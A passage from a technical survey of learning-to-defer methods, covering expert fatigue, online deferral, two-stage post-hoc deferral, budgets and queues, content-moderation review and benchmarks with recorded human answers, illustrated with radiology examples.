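Estimates of this kind need answers for every label. A context set of 50 films covers at most half of 100 labels, so the estimates for the rest come from the prior alone. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) tested this method with experts who tire. They found that it did badly on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and attributed this to the class-by-class counting.

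Strong and colleagues followed this work in 2026 with *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, which examines newcomers who differ from everyone in the training population. If all the radiologists in the training data were good at pneumonia and poor at collapsed lungs, a network that receives one skill estimate per label can learn to defer whenever the film looks like pneumonia. This shortcut fails with a newcomer who has the opposite strengths. The identity-free method gives the deferral rule the classifier's confidence in its top label and the expert's estimated skill on that label, but not the label's name, so renaming the labels can't change its decisions. Training uses only the context sets, so it needs no further expert answers. On medical images and on ImageNet-16H, which has answers from real people, the method worked better with unseen experts than earlier methods did and used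 fewer answers. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) also reduces the number of expert answers needed for training, by using semi-supervised learning to fill in the training population's missing answers.

### Skill that changes with time

Even a familiar radiologist may read the same kind of film more accurately at nine than at noon. Mou and colleagues use a deferral score that changes with time and assume that the classification task stays the same. They compared the recurrent network described earlier, which gets feedback on the expert's recent answers, with a simpler system that has a separate deferral output for each position in a work session. For their main test, they simulated experts from the accuracy curves of three real CIFAR-10H annotators over 50 images. The table shows system accuracy in per cent.

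| Method | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about time | 90.4 | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| One deferral output per position | 93.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| Recurrent network | 93.7 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| Recurrent network without feedback | 93.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 |

Nearly all of the gain came from learning how an expert's accuracy usually changes over a session. Feedback about the expert's recent answers added at most 0.36 points, because each annotator's accuracy followed the same curve in training and testing. Feedback helped somewhat more when the expert departed from that curve, adding 0.58 points during a temporary 15-point drop in annotator 454's accuracy. A hospital that knows its radiologists tire before lunch can therefore get most of the benefit without checking their answers throughout the day.

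Mou and colleagues also replayed the annotators' actual answers in their original order. The recurrent network scored 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points higher than the system without information about time, close to the simulated gains. With 200 answers per annotator, the 95% intervals were wide (1.7 to 6.0 and 0.5 to 3.3 for the first two gains), and the third gain could have been chance. The replay is better evidence than the simulation, where accuracy depended only on position in the session, not on the image.

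In a test on chest X-rays, the simulated radiologist's accuracy followed the pattern of radiology residents over a working week. Either method raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.792 to about 0.836. This area is the probability that a system scores a random film with a finding above a random film without it. The experimenters had exaggerated the changes in accuracy to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain in a real clinic would probably be smaller.

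#### When deferring causes the fatigue

Time of day passes whatever the system does, but workload depends on the system's own decisions. Zhang and colleagues assume that the expert's accuracy depends on $u$, the number of cases already deferred in the session. It first rises as the expert warms up and then falls:

$$A(u)=\begin{cases}A_0+(A_{\text{peak}}-A_0)\,(u/u_1)^2 & \text{if } u\le u_1,\\[4pt] A_{\text{base}}+\dfrac{A_{\text{peak}}-A_{\text{base}}}{1+\exp\big(s(u-u_2)\big)} & \text{if } u>u_1.\end{cases}$$

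Here $A_0$, $A_{\text{peak}}$ and $A_{\text{base}}$ are the expert's accuracies at the start, at the peak and after complete fatigue. The peak comes after $u_1$ cases, the decline is halfway done after $u_2$, and $s$ sets how steep the decline is. With one of the paper's sets of values, in a session of 200 cases, the expert's accuracy starts at 0.90 and reaches 1.00 after ten deferred cases. It then falls to 0.98 after 50, 0.85 after 75 and 0.72 after 100.

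Comparing the expert's current accuracy with the classifier's is no longer optimal, because each deferral changes how accurate the expert will be on later cases. Suppose two films remain. The radiologist is right with probability 0.95 on the next film they read and 0.70 on the one after that. The classifier is right with probability 0.93 on the first film and 0.60 on the second. The usual rule defers both, for an expected 1.65 correct answers. If the classifier decides the first film instead, the radiologist is still fresh for the second and reads it with accuracy 0.95, which raises the expected number to 1.88.

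Zhang and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from the total reward over a whole session. The policy's inputs are the current case and the expert's workload so far, and its reward is one point for each correct final answer. A penalty is adjusted during training to keep the number of deferrals within chosen limits. On four image datasets, the policy was generally more accurate than four earlier deferral methods at every level of coverage, including with fatigue curves not used in training.

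These results all come from simulated experts, whose fatigue was severe in the main tests. On CIFAR-100, their accuracy could fall from a peak of 80–100% to 40–50%, below the classifier's 65%, whereas the mammography study cited by Mou and colleagues found that specificity fell by 11 points. The policy was also the most accurate in a separate test where the expert stayed above 80% throughout, so its lead doesn't depend on severe fatigue. None of the simulated experts recovered within a session. All four earlier methods assume that the expert's accuracy is constant, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of planning ahead from the benefit of knowing the workload.

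### Experts who come and go

A hospital may also have to learn while its staff changes from one case to the next. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that starts without training data. For each case, the system receives the features and the list of available experts, chooses an action, and learns only whether that action was right and what it cost. If the radiologist reads the film, the system gets no feedback on whether the classifier would have been right. The cases and the list of experts may vary in any way, but the probabilities of the labels given the features stay fixed.

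The system gives each action a linear score and usually takes the available action with the highest score, but with a small probability $\gamma$ it picks an available action at random. It then updates the scores with a gradient step that gives more weight to outcomes of actions it rarely takes. The random choices let the system detect when a radiologist's accuracy has recovered after a bad spell, but they also make some diagnoses random. With two labels, three radiologists and $\gamma=0.05$, the system would announce "pneumonia" at random on 1% of films and "no pneumonia" on another 1%, which few hospitals would accept.

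Dang and colleagues bound the regret, the difference between the system's total expected loss and that of the best fixed linear rule chosen in hindsight. After $T$ cases, the regret grows at most in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, so the bound on average regret per case shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$, and halving it takes eight times as many cases. If one action's score usually stands out clearly, the regret grows like $\sqrt T$, and halving the average takes only four times as many cases. The bound grows with the number of actions to the power 1.5.

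The guarantee is weaker than it may appear when an expert's skill drifts, because the best fixed rule can follow the drift only if the features include something that reveals it, such as the time of day, and a linear score can use it. The proof also assumes that the surrogate's minimizability gap is zero. In the earlier example with four kinds of film, that gap stayed above zero even though a perfect linear system existed.

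### When people and models fail on the same cases

Cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. In the imputation experiment on CIFAR-10H, the average annotator was right on 95.2% of all images, but the reported averages imply an accuracy of about 93% on the images that the system deferred. A hospital that relied on a radiologist's overall accuracy would probably overestimate how often the radiologist is right on the films its classifier defers.

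Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Human-AI Dependence for Learning to Defer*, argue that a deferral loss should make use of this dependence. A simple calculation shows how it enters. Suppose that, out of 100 similar films, the radiologist and the classifier both read 50 correctly, only the radiologist reads 20 correctly, only the classifier reads 10 correctly, and both misread 20. The optimal rule compares the radiologist's 70 correct answers with the classifier's 60. The 50 shared ones cancel, so without a fee, the system should defer exactly when

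$$\Pr(\text{only the expert is right}\mid x)>\Pr(\text{only the classifier is right}\mid x).$$

The best decision still depends only on the two accuracies, but the correlation between the two readers' errors makes that decision easier to learn from limited data. If the hospital measures both accuracies on the same $n$ films, the variance of the estimated difference is $0.29/n$. If it measures them on separate sets of $n$ films, the variance is $0.45/n$. Having both read the same 290 films therefore estimates the difference as precisely as having each read a separate set of 450.

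*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) uses dependence to make up for missing observations. Its system decides which expert gets a case and what extra information that expert receives. Suppose a hospital has a radiologist's reading of every training film, but has paid to retrieve the patient's history and have the radiologist reread the film for only half of them. The hospital wants to know how often the radiologist errs when given the history.

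The usual correction counts each of the repeated readings twice, which adds noise. In an ordinary deferral loss, the implied cost of an action is a fixed upper limit minus the average weighted saving. If the limit is 1.1, there are no fees, and the radiologist never errs with the history, the true cost is zero. But if the hospital happens to get histories for 55 out of 100 films instead of 50, the estimated cost is $1.1-2\times0.55\times1.1$, or −0.11, an error that comes entirely from the number of histories retrieved.

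The proposed method instead estimates three probabilities. The first is the radiologist's error rate without the history, which every film helps to estimate. The other two are error rates with the history, one for films that the radiologist reads correctly without it and one for films that they misread without it. If the three probabilities are 0.20, 0.02 and 0.40, the overall error rate with the history is $0.8\times0.02+0.2\times0.40$, or 0.096. Retrieving the history is worthwhile if the fee is below the reduction in the error rate, 0.104. The method is Bayes-consistent, and it reduces the variance when the two conditional error rates are the same across many films.

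The method had the lowest average loss at every fee when it trained on all the extra information, both on FEVER, a fact-checking task in which the system can retrieve passages, and on a task in which it can buy sensitive personal data. With the same number of paid observations, training on some of the extra information for each case usually did better than buying all of it for fewer cases. The experimenters measured these losses on the same development data they used to choose the reference expert, which may make the method look slightly better than it would on new cases.

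## Adding deferral to a finished model within a budget of expert time

A hospital may want to add deferral to a classifier that is impractical to retrain. In *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023), Mao, Mohri and colleagues pointed out that retraining a large language model together with a deferral rule could take weeks or months. Two-stage learning leaves the classifier as it is and trains only the deferral rule. The classifier therefore can't specialise in the films that the radiologist reads badly, but a large classifier has less to gain from specialising than a small one.

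For a finished classifier, the optimal rule uses the classifier's own probability of being right, $a(x)$, and defers a film when $\alpha(x)-\beta>a(x)$.

### Training only the deferral rule

In the two-stage setting, the classifier is one decider among several. Its cost on a film is $c_0=\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}$, and the cost of expert $j$ is $c_j=\mathbf{1}\{m_j\neq y\}+\beta_j$. The deferral rule $r(x)$ picks one decider, so the system loss on a film is

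$$\sum_{j=0}^{J}c_j\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=j\}.$$

To train the rule, the hospital only needs to know whether the classifier was right on each film. It should check this on films that were not used to train the classifier, since the classifier can't have memorised them.

The 2023 surrogate gives each decider a score, turns the scores into probabilities $p_0,\dots,p_J$ with a softmax, and minimizes

$$-\mathbf{1}\{h(x)=y\}\ln p_0(x)-\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-c_j)\ln p_j(x).$$

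Training adjusts only the experts' scores and keeps the classifier's score fixed. This doesn't limit the probabilities the softmax can produce, because they depend only on differences between scores. At the minimum of the loss, $p_0$ is proportional to $a(x)$ and $p_j$ to $\alpha_j(x)-\beta_j$, so the best decider gets the highest probability. The theory assumes that no cost exceeds 1, but the combined cost of a wrong answer and a fee does.

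Mao and colleagues bound the system's excess loss by a sum of two terms. The first covers the classifier's excess error over the best possible classifier, because a better classifier could lower the loss on a film by at most the difference between the two classifiers' error probabilities. The second covers the deferral rule. For one expert without a fee, it is at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if the surrogate is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum. For example, if the classifier is 3 percentage points worse than the best one and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the system is within 5 points of the best possible system and within 2 points of the best deferral rule for the same classifier.

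In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a very small network alone was right on 70.6% of images. When the system could defer to larger networks as experts with no fee, it was right on 72.6% with one expert, 75.8% with two and 77.7% with three. With fees of 0.30 to 0.34, it deferred less and reached only 72.4% with all three. The researchers knew of no established two-stage method to compare it with.

The 2023 loss shares a weakness with the softmax surrogate. On a film that both the classifier and the radiologist read correctly, the loss is smallest when their probabilities are equal, even though choosing either one would give the right answer. A small deferral model may have to give up accuracy on other films to bring these probabilities close together. Mao and colleagues proved realizable consistency only for the case where each expert's cost is constant and does not include the expert's errors.

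The 2025 paper by Mao and colleagues removes this restriction for one classifier and one expert. With a single deferral score $s(x)$, and deferral when $s(x)>0$, the loss is

$$c_0\ln\big(1+e^{-s(x)}\big)+c_1\ln\big(1+e^{s(x)}\big).$$

If there is no fee, a film that both read correctly now adds nothing to the loss. The first term raises the score when only the classifier was wrong, and the second lowers it when only the radiologist was wrong. The loss can also handle fees because its weights are the costs themselves. At the minimum, the sigmoid of the score is the classifier's expected cost divided by the sum of both expected costs. For the faint shadow that the patient's history usually explains, the expected cost is 0.40 for the classifier and 0.14 for the radiologist, so the sigmoid is 0.74 and the system defers. Narasimhan and colleagues proposed this loss in 2022, and the 2025 paper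 adds the proof that it is realizable consistent.

For $n$ deciders, counting the classifier as one, the realizable-consistency theorem needs a much stronger assumption, that at most one decider is right on any case. This assumption keeps the weights from going negative. Without fees, the weight on decider $j$ is the number of other deciders who were wrong, minus $n$, plus 2. If exactly one decider was right, that decider gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0. But if a classifier and two radiologists all read an easy film correctly, as often happens, each gets −1. The experiments satisfied the assumption by giving three simulated experts separate sets of classes. On four image datasets, the new loss scored 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points higher than the 2023 loss, though Mao and colleagues claim only that it matches the older loss on such data.

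### How a fee makes joint training underfit

Two-stage training also avoids the underfitting that a consultation fee causes when the classifier is trained with the softmax surrogate. The fee puts extra weight on wrong labels, and Narasimhan and colleagues identify this as label smoothing, which trains a classifier as if each case had a small chance of carrying any label.

This differs from the underfitting that many experts can cause, because a fee shrinks the ideal differences between label scores, while adding experts leaves them unchanged. Without a fee, the score of a label that is certain to be correct should exceed the other labels' scores by as much as possible. With a fee of 0.1 and an expert who is always wrong, it should exceed them by only $\ln 11$, or about 2.4, so a small error in training can put a wrong label first.

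Narasimhan and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-100 with a larger network as the expert, and raised the penalty for deferring from 0 towards 1. As the penalty rose, the small network's label probabilities became steadily more uniform. Its accuracy fell even on the training images, so it was underfitting. The one-vs-all loss underfits in the same way once it includes the penalty.

Their remedy is to keep the fee out of the classifier's training. The first version, threshold correction, is the compare-confidence method with a single network. The hospital trains the network without a fee, using a softmax for the class probabilities and a separate sigmoid for the expert's accuracy. For each new film, the system then subtracts the fee from the estimated accuracy and compares the result with the highest class probability. The fee is used only in this comparison, so the hospital can change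 it at any time. The excess system loss is at most $1+\beta$ times the average total error in the class probabilities, plus twice the average error in the estimate of the expert's accuracy.

The second version also suits a classifier that someone else trained. It freezes the classifier and trains only a deferral score with the two-decider loss above. If the fee changes, only the deferral score needs retraining. Mao and colleagues wrote that the post-hoc methods of 2022 don't apply to a classifier trained in the standard way, but the two-decider loss gives the optimal rule for any fixed classifier.

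Which version works better depends on how accurate the classifier's probabilities are. On simulated data with a linear classifier, which could not estimate them well, training a deferral score worked better. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, threshold correction did slightly better. Both beat the joint losses at most deferral rates, especially when the fee was high and the system deferred few images. At high fees, the joint systems were much less accurate than an ordinary classifier that never deferred. But when the expert was a larger network trained on all classes, deferring wherever the classifier was least confident worked almost as well as either version.

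### A score that allows a new threshold

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* trains a score for a fixed classifier. The hospital can change the deferral rate by changing the threshold on this score. The method gives each film two weights, one for the classifier's performance and one for the expert's. With 0-1 errors, each weight is 1 for a right answer and $e^{-1/\gamma}$ for a wrong one, where the temperature $\gamma$ sets how strongly errors count. At the paper's usual temperature of 0.5, a wrong answer has a weight of 0.135.

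Training then fits a score $s(x)$ that separates films with a high classifier weight from films with a high expert weight. It minimizes the average of

$$e^{-\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}/\gamma}\,\lambda_+(s(x))+e^{-\mathbf{1}\{m\neq y\}/\gamma}\,\lambda_-(s(x)),$$

where $\lambda_+$ favours high scores and $\lambda_-$ low ones. The best score rises with the ratio of the two average weights at $x$, which is the density ratio in the title. For the faint shadow with a telling history, where the classifier is right with probability 0.60 and the radiologist with 0.88, the average weights are 0.65 and 0.90, so the ratio is 0.73. For the clear film, with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.95, it is 1.02. The system defers films with low scores. To hand over 10% of films, the hospital computes the scores of some past films and sets the threshold so that a tenth of them fall below it.

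Moving the threshold is exactly right only in special cases. The paper's consistency theorem for 0-1 errors fixes the temperatures and the threshold for one particular fee, and any fee above zero requires different temperatures for the classifier and the expert. With equal temperatures, the score can rank films in the wrong order. Suppose the classifier and the radiologist are right with probabilities 0.50 and 0.70 on one film, and 0.10 and 0.25 on another. Deferring gains 0.20 on the first film and 0.15 on the second, but the ratios are 0.77 and 0.63, so the second film, which has the lower ratio, goes to the radiologist first. A higher temperature makes such mistakes rarer, but it also brings the weights of right and wrong answers closer together, which weakens the training signal.

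In the experiments, the system still did well across deferral rates. The base classifiers and experts were networks of different sizes, trained on CIFAR-100 and medical images, some with wrong labels or rare classes. On clean data, all methods performed similarly. On most of the corrupted data, the density-ratio score beat both the 2023 two-stage loss and deferral by confidence alone. The strongest competitor was a regression that predicts the classifier's correctness minus the expert's. Its ideal output is $a(x)-\alpha(x)$, which ranks films correctly for every fee. It did best on two of the corrupted datasets but failed badly on a third, where the expert had seen few examples of some tissue types.

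### A cap on deferrals acts like a fee

Hospitals often have a fixed amount of radiologist time rather than a price for each reading. The gain from deferring a film is $\alpha(x)-\max_k\eta_k(x)$, or $\alpha(x)-a(x)$ for a finished classifier that may not choose the most likely label. If there is time for only a few deferrals, the hospital minimizes expected error by deferring films in descending order of gain until it reaches the limit or the gain is no longer positive. If a film left out had a higher gain than one deferred, swapping the two would lower the expected error.

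Here are ten films on a day when the radiologist has time for three:

| Film | $\max_k\eta_k(x)$ | $\alpha(x)$ | Gain from deferring | Decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.35 | Radiologist |
| B | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.22 | Radiologist |
| C | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 | Radiologist |
| D | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.12 | Classifier |
| E | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.10 | Classifier |
| F | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.07 | Classifier |
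| G | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.06 | Classifier |
| H | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 | Classifier |
| I | 0.98 | 0.96 | −0.02 | Classifier |
| J | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 | Classifier |

The classifier alone would get 7.50 films right on average. Deferring A, B and C raises this to 8.22. Deferring G, A and J, the three films the classifier is least sure about, gives only 7.86. With unlimited time, the radiologist would read A to G, and the average would be 8.57.

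Any fee between 0.12 and 0.15 would have led to the same three deferrals. The cap therefore has the same effect as setting a fee in that range, without charging one. The hospital can also use the cap to see what more expert time is worth, since a fourth reading would add 0.12 correct diagnoses.

Okati and colleagues prove the general result. For any fixed classifier and a cap $b$ on the share of deferred cases, the best rule defers when the gain $g(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$, which is the value of $\tau\ge 0$ that minimizes

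$$\tau b+\mathbb{E}\big[\max(g(x)-\tau,\,0)\big].$$

If the cap is loose enough, $t$ is zero and the system defers every film with a positive gain. The same rule works for other loss functions if the gain is the classifier's expected loss minus the expert's.

Ranking requires all the films at once. If films arrive one at a time, the hospital has to set the threshold in advance, and the number of deferrals varies. If ten independent films arrive each day and each has a 30% chance of exceeding the threshold, more than three exceed it on 35% of days, and some of those have to wait.

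### When deferred cases wait in a queue

When deferred cases wait in a queue, each deferral delays others, so the harm it does depends on how many cases are already waiting. Deferral may also be the system's only source of feedback, because nobody checks the answers that the classifier gives alone. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (October 2026) studies both effects for a language model backed by human experts. In each round, a question may arrive, and the model gives an answer and one of $K$ confidence levels. For example, the confidence level can be the number of answers that agree when the model answers the question 20 times. The system either gives the model's answer or puts the question in a queue of limited length. The experts answer a random number of queued questions per round and are always right.

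The costs are $c_e$ for each wrong answer, $c_{\text{exp}}$ for each deferral and $c_{\text{hold}}$ per round for each waiting question. Let $a_j$ be the model's accuracy at confidence level $j$, and let $b$ be the number of questions waiting. In round $t$, the best policy defers when

$$c_e(1-a_j)>M_t(b).$$

The right-hand side is the consultation fee plus the expected rise in future costs from making the queue one question longer. It plays the role of $\beta$ in the optimal rule, but it grows with the queue. Dynamic programming computes it by working backwards from the last round.

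In the paper's main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a deferral and 0.03 for a round of waiting. In each round, the experts answer one question with probability 0.35. In the last round, with no questions waiting, the policy defers if the model's accuracy is below 0.69, the highest threshold it uses. The threshold falls to 0.35 with four questions waiting and to 0.09 with seven.

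The accuracies $a_j$ are unknown at first, and only completed reviews reveal them. The paper's algorithm, KL-PBD, handles this by being pessimistic about the model:

1. Start by assuming that the model's accuracy is zero at every confidence level.
2. Whenever experts finish a review, update the share of correct answers at that level and compute a lower confidence bound, the smallest accuracy still compatible with the reviews so far.
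3. Treat these bounds as the true accuracies and compute $M_t(b)$ from them.
4. Defer if the bound for the current question is below the resulting threshold.

With 100,000 rounds, twenty correct answers in a row give a lower bound of only 0.50, and forty give 0.71. The system uses this bound because, if it used the observed share of correct answers, a few lucky answers could lead it to accept every later answer at that level, and it would never receive the reviews that could correct the mistake. When the estimate is too low, the system keeps deferring and collecting reviews, which correct it.

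The regret is the expected extra cost compared with the best policy that knows all the accuracies and faces the same queue. After $T$ rounds, it is at most of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors, so the bound grows about tenfold when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold. If each accuracy is at least $\gamma$ away from every threshold it is compared with, the regret grows only like $K\log T/\gamma$. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do much better in general.

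The experiments tested two language models on two sets of mathematics questions and one set of medical questions, with simulated experts. A less cautious version of the algorithm had the lowest regret in all six combinations of model and question set, as little as a quarter of the original's. A system that used the share of a model's answers that agreed as an estimate of its accuracy did reasonably well in mathematics. On the medical questions, its regret was 20 to 65 times that of the less cautious version, because even unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time for the larger model and 68% for the smaller one. Real experts make mistakes, so their reviews would be less informative than the theory assumes.

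#### Deciding which posts moderators review

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study a queue in which the classifier's answer applies while a case waits for review. When a post arrives, the platform keeps or removes it at once and may also send it for human review. Each post has an unknown harm per period, which is negative if the post is benign, and people see it for a limited time. A reviewer learns the true harm and reverses the first decision if it was wrong.

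The value of a review is the loss it can prevent. Suppose posts of a certain type do 5 units of harm per period with probability 0.2 and 2 units of good with probability 0.8. Keeping them loses 1.0 per period on average, and removing them loses 1.6. Without a review, the platform should keep them, so a review can prevent an average loss of 1.0 per period. Reviewing a post that is certain to do 0.1 units of harm gains nothing, because the platform can simply remove it. Many platforms send posts for review when their average harm is close to zero. That policy would pick the second post before the first type, because an average harm of 0.1 is closer to zero than −0.6.

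BACID, an algorithm by Lykouris and Weng, multiplies a post's preventable loss per period by its lifetime and a fixed weight. It admits the post for review if the result exceeds the number of posts of the same type already waiting. With a preventable loss of 1.0, a lifetime of 100 periods and a weight of 0.1, it admits posts until ten of that type are waiting. Because the queue length sets the threshold for admission, the platform doesn't need to forecast how many posts will arrive. Reviewers then work on the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how hard each type is to review.

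Regret is measured against a policy with the same average reviewing capacity but no waiting for admitted posts. If the platform knows the distribution of harm for each of $K$ types of post, the average regret per period is at most of order $\sqrt{K\ell_{\max}}$, where $\ell_{\max}$ is the longest lifetime of a post. Relying only on the classifier or only on reviewers can give a regret of order $\ell_{\max}$.

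When the distributions are unknown, the learning version starts with optimistic estimates of how much loss a review can prevent, so it reviews unfamiliar types more often. Lykouris and Weng show that this isn't enough, because a review also helps the platform decide whether to keep or remove later posts of the same type, and the admission rule doesn't count that benefit. Their algorithm therefore also admits posts whose type it might be classifying wrongly. These posts go into a separate queue that is reviewed first and holds only one post at a time, so that learning doesn't use up the reviewers' capacity. KL-PBD doesn't need such a queue, because its reviews only show how far to trust the language model and never change the model's answers.

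### Choosing what to send with a case

A radiologist may use their time better if the patient's history comes with the film. Montreuil and colleagues' system chooses both an expert and such extra information, or advice, before it sees the advice. For each expert, the best policy first finds the advice option, which may be no advice, with the lowest total loss from errors and fees. It then picks the expert whose best option has the lowest loss.

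Suppose radiologist A misreads 20% of a certain kind of film without the patient's history and 8% with it, while radiologist B misreads 15% without it and 14% with it. Retrieving the history adds 0.05 to the expected loss, and consulting either radiologist adds nothing. Without the history, B is the better choice. But A with the history has an expected loss of 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13, lower than B's 0.15 without it, so the film should go to A with the history.

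Such a system can use one score to choose the expert and another for each expert to choose the advice. Training it on the product of the two smooth losses fails even with unlimited data. Suppose an expert's expected cost is $u$ without advice and $v$ with it. With exponential losses and an advice score $t$, training minimizes $ue^{-t}+ve^{t}$ over $t$, which gives $2\sqrt{uv}$. The system then chooses the expert by comparing $2\sqrt{uv}$ across experts, although it should compare the smaller of $u$ and $v$ for each expert.

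In an example from Montreuil and colleagues, the first expert has a cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second has a cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. But $2\sqrt{uv}$, where $u$ and $v$ are an expert's two costs, is 0.60 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second, so the system picks the second and doubles the cost. The high cost with advice counts against the first expert even though the system would never request that advice. The logistic loss fails in the same way.

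Treating each pair of expert and advice as a single action avoids this problem, and the softmax surrogate over all pairs is Bayes-consistent. However, missing advice adds noise when training with this surrogate. The earlier method, based on a reference expert's errors, reduces that noise. When all the advice was available in training, the earlier method did only slightly better than the softmax surrogate. At one fee level for each task, the average loss on fact-checking was 0.576 for the earlier method and 0.584 for the softmax surrogate, and on fraud detection it was 0.253 and 0.258.

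## Results with real human decisions

Most experiments so far used simulated experts, such as a program that is always right on five classes and guesses on the other five. The experimenter then knows the expert's accuracy on every case and can check whether training with a given loss leads to the best deferral rule. A hospital can't use such a test to estimate how much it would gain, because the experimenter chose the expert's strengths.

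A second kind of experiment has people label all the cases in advance, and the experimenter looks up their answer whenever the system defers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) does this with 475 people who rated AI outputs, using their ratings only where an AI rater had low confidence. The recorded answers contain real human mistakes, but the people who gave them weren't working with a deferral system, so this kind of experiment can't show whether they would answer differently if a model deferred its hard cases to them.

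Some experiments use human labels but partly simulate the experts. Dang and colleagues divided the labels in CIFAR-10H into three groups, treated each as one expert, and added noise so that each expert was knowledgeable about only four of the ten classes. The deferral rule therefore has to learn differences between experts that are largely artificial.

### The 2023 benchmark

Mozannar and colleagues compared seven methods on five datasets of recorded human answers.

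| Dataset | Task | Cases | Human answer | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Will a defendant reoffend? | 1,000 | Separate from the label | Linear |
| CIFAR-10H | Ten kinds of object | 10,000 | Separate from the label | Pretrained network |
| ImageNet-16H | Sixteen kinds of object, at four noise levels | 1,200 | Separate from the label | Pretrained network, only the last layer retrained |
| Hate speech | Hateful, offensive or neither | 25,000 | One of several annotators | Small network on top of a pretrained one |
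| Chest X-rays | Four findings, each present or absent | 4,000 | One of several annotators | Network pretrained on other films |

For the tweets and X-rays, the label is the annotators' consensus, and the human answer is drawn at random from the same annotations. This makes the human look more accurate than an equally skilled person who did not help set the label. Suppose three radiologists each read 80% of films correctly, make their mistakes independently, and set the label by majority vote. Each of the three agrees with the label 84% of the time, but an equally good fourth radiologist agrees with it only 74% of the time.

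The table shows system accuracy in per cent, averaged over five random splits of the data. Every method used the same learning rate and number of training rounds. "Confidence alone" means deferring whenever the classifier's highest probability is below a threshold tuned on held-out data.

| Task | Confidence alone | Compare-confidence | Softmax surrogate | One-vs-all | Realizable surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
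| COMPAS | 67.8 | 67.7 | 66.8 | 68.2 | 67.0 |
| CIFAR-10H | 96.6 | 96.8 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 96.9 |
| Hate speech | 92.6 | 92.1 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 92.4 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 80 | 91.0 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 91.2 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 95 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 86.5 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 110 | 80.9 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 125 | 75.6 | 74.3 | 70.7 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| X-rays, collapsed lung | 97.2 | 97.8 | 96.3 | 97.8 | 97.6 |
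| X-rays, airspace opacity | 89.9 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 91.3 |

The other two methods, the mixture-of-experts loss and the triage method of Okati and colleagues, came last on every task except collapsed lung. The triage method was at a disadvantage because it was designed for data that include the probability of each human answer, not just one answer per case.

Confidence alone had the highest accuracy on four of the nine tasks and the realizable surrogate on three. Their average accuracies over all nine were 86.6% and 86.5%, compared with 86.2% for compare-confidence, 86.1% for one-vs-all and 85.4% for the softmax surrogate. Many of the differences are too small to mean much. An ImageNet-16H test set has about 240 images, so one image changes the accuracy by 0.4 points.

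With deferral, the combined system often beat both the human and the classifier. But on the two other X-ray findings, no method did better than the human, and the realizable surrogate simply deferred to the human.

Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying compare-confidence first. They suggest the softmax and one-vs-all losses for flexible models such as deep networks, and the realizable surrogate when the aim is accuracy, especially if the model must be small. They also write that compare-confidence outperforms confidence alone, but with these human answers it did worse on six of the nine tasks. A hospital should therefore also test confidence alone, which doesn't require modelling the radiologist.

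### Why the gaps are larger with simulated experts

With simulated experts, joint training beat compare-confidence by 6 to 8 points in the two-group experiment and in the CIFAR-10 test with few training images. One likely reason these gaps were larger is that the simulated experts' skills were so uneven. Chow's rule is already optimal for an expert who is equally accurate on every case, and real annotators are closer to this. The average CIFAR-10H annotator's accuracy differs by only about 7 points between cats and horses, whereas a typical simulated expert is 100% accurate on some classes and 10% accurate on others.

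Mozannar and Sontag varied this unevenness in their chest X-ray experiment, in which the simulated radiologist could be more accurate on films with support devices. They measured the area under the ROC curve at each method's best coverage. When the radiologist was right on 70% of all films, the softmax surrogate beat compare-confidence by an average of 0.007 across five findings, and compare-confidence did no better than confidence alone. When the radiologist was always right on films with devices, the softmax surrogate's lead over compare-confidence rose to 0.027.

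Model capacity is probably another reason. Specialising helped the linear model in the two-group experiment, but most models in the benchmark build on pretrained networks that already recognise objects or language well. The annotators of the images and tweets also had no side information like a patient's history.

In more recent work, the losses that Montreuil and colleagues compared also performed much more similarly on CIFAR-10H, whose answers came from 2,571 online workers, than with simulated experts. In an early run with 20 answers per image, one joint loss reached its accuracy by deferring at least 99% of the images to people. Modelling the expert can still help where real skill varies, as in Mou and colleagues' replay of annotators who were getting tired.

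### Breast cancer and tuberculosis screening

The best-known medical study of deferral, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), also replays recorded decisions. It presents CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which works with a finished diagnostic model that the hospital may not modify. For each patient, CoDoC's only input is that model's confidence score $z$.

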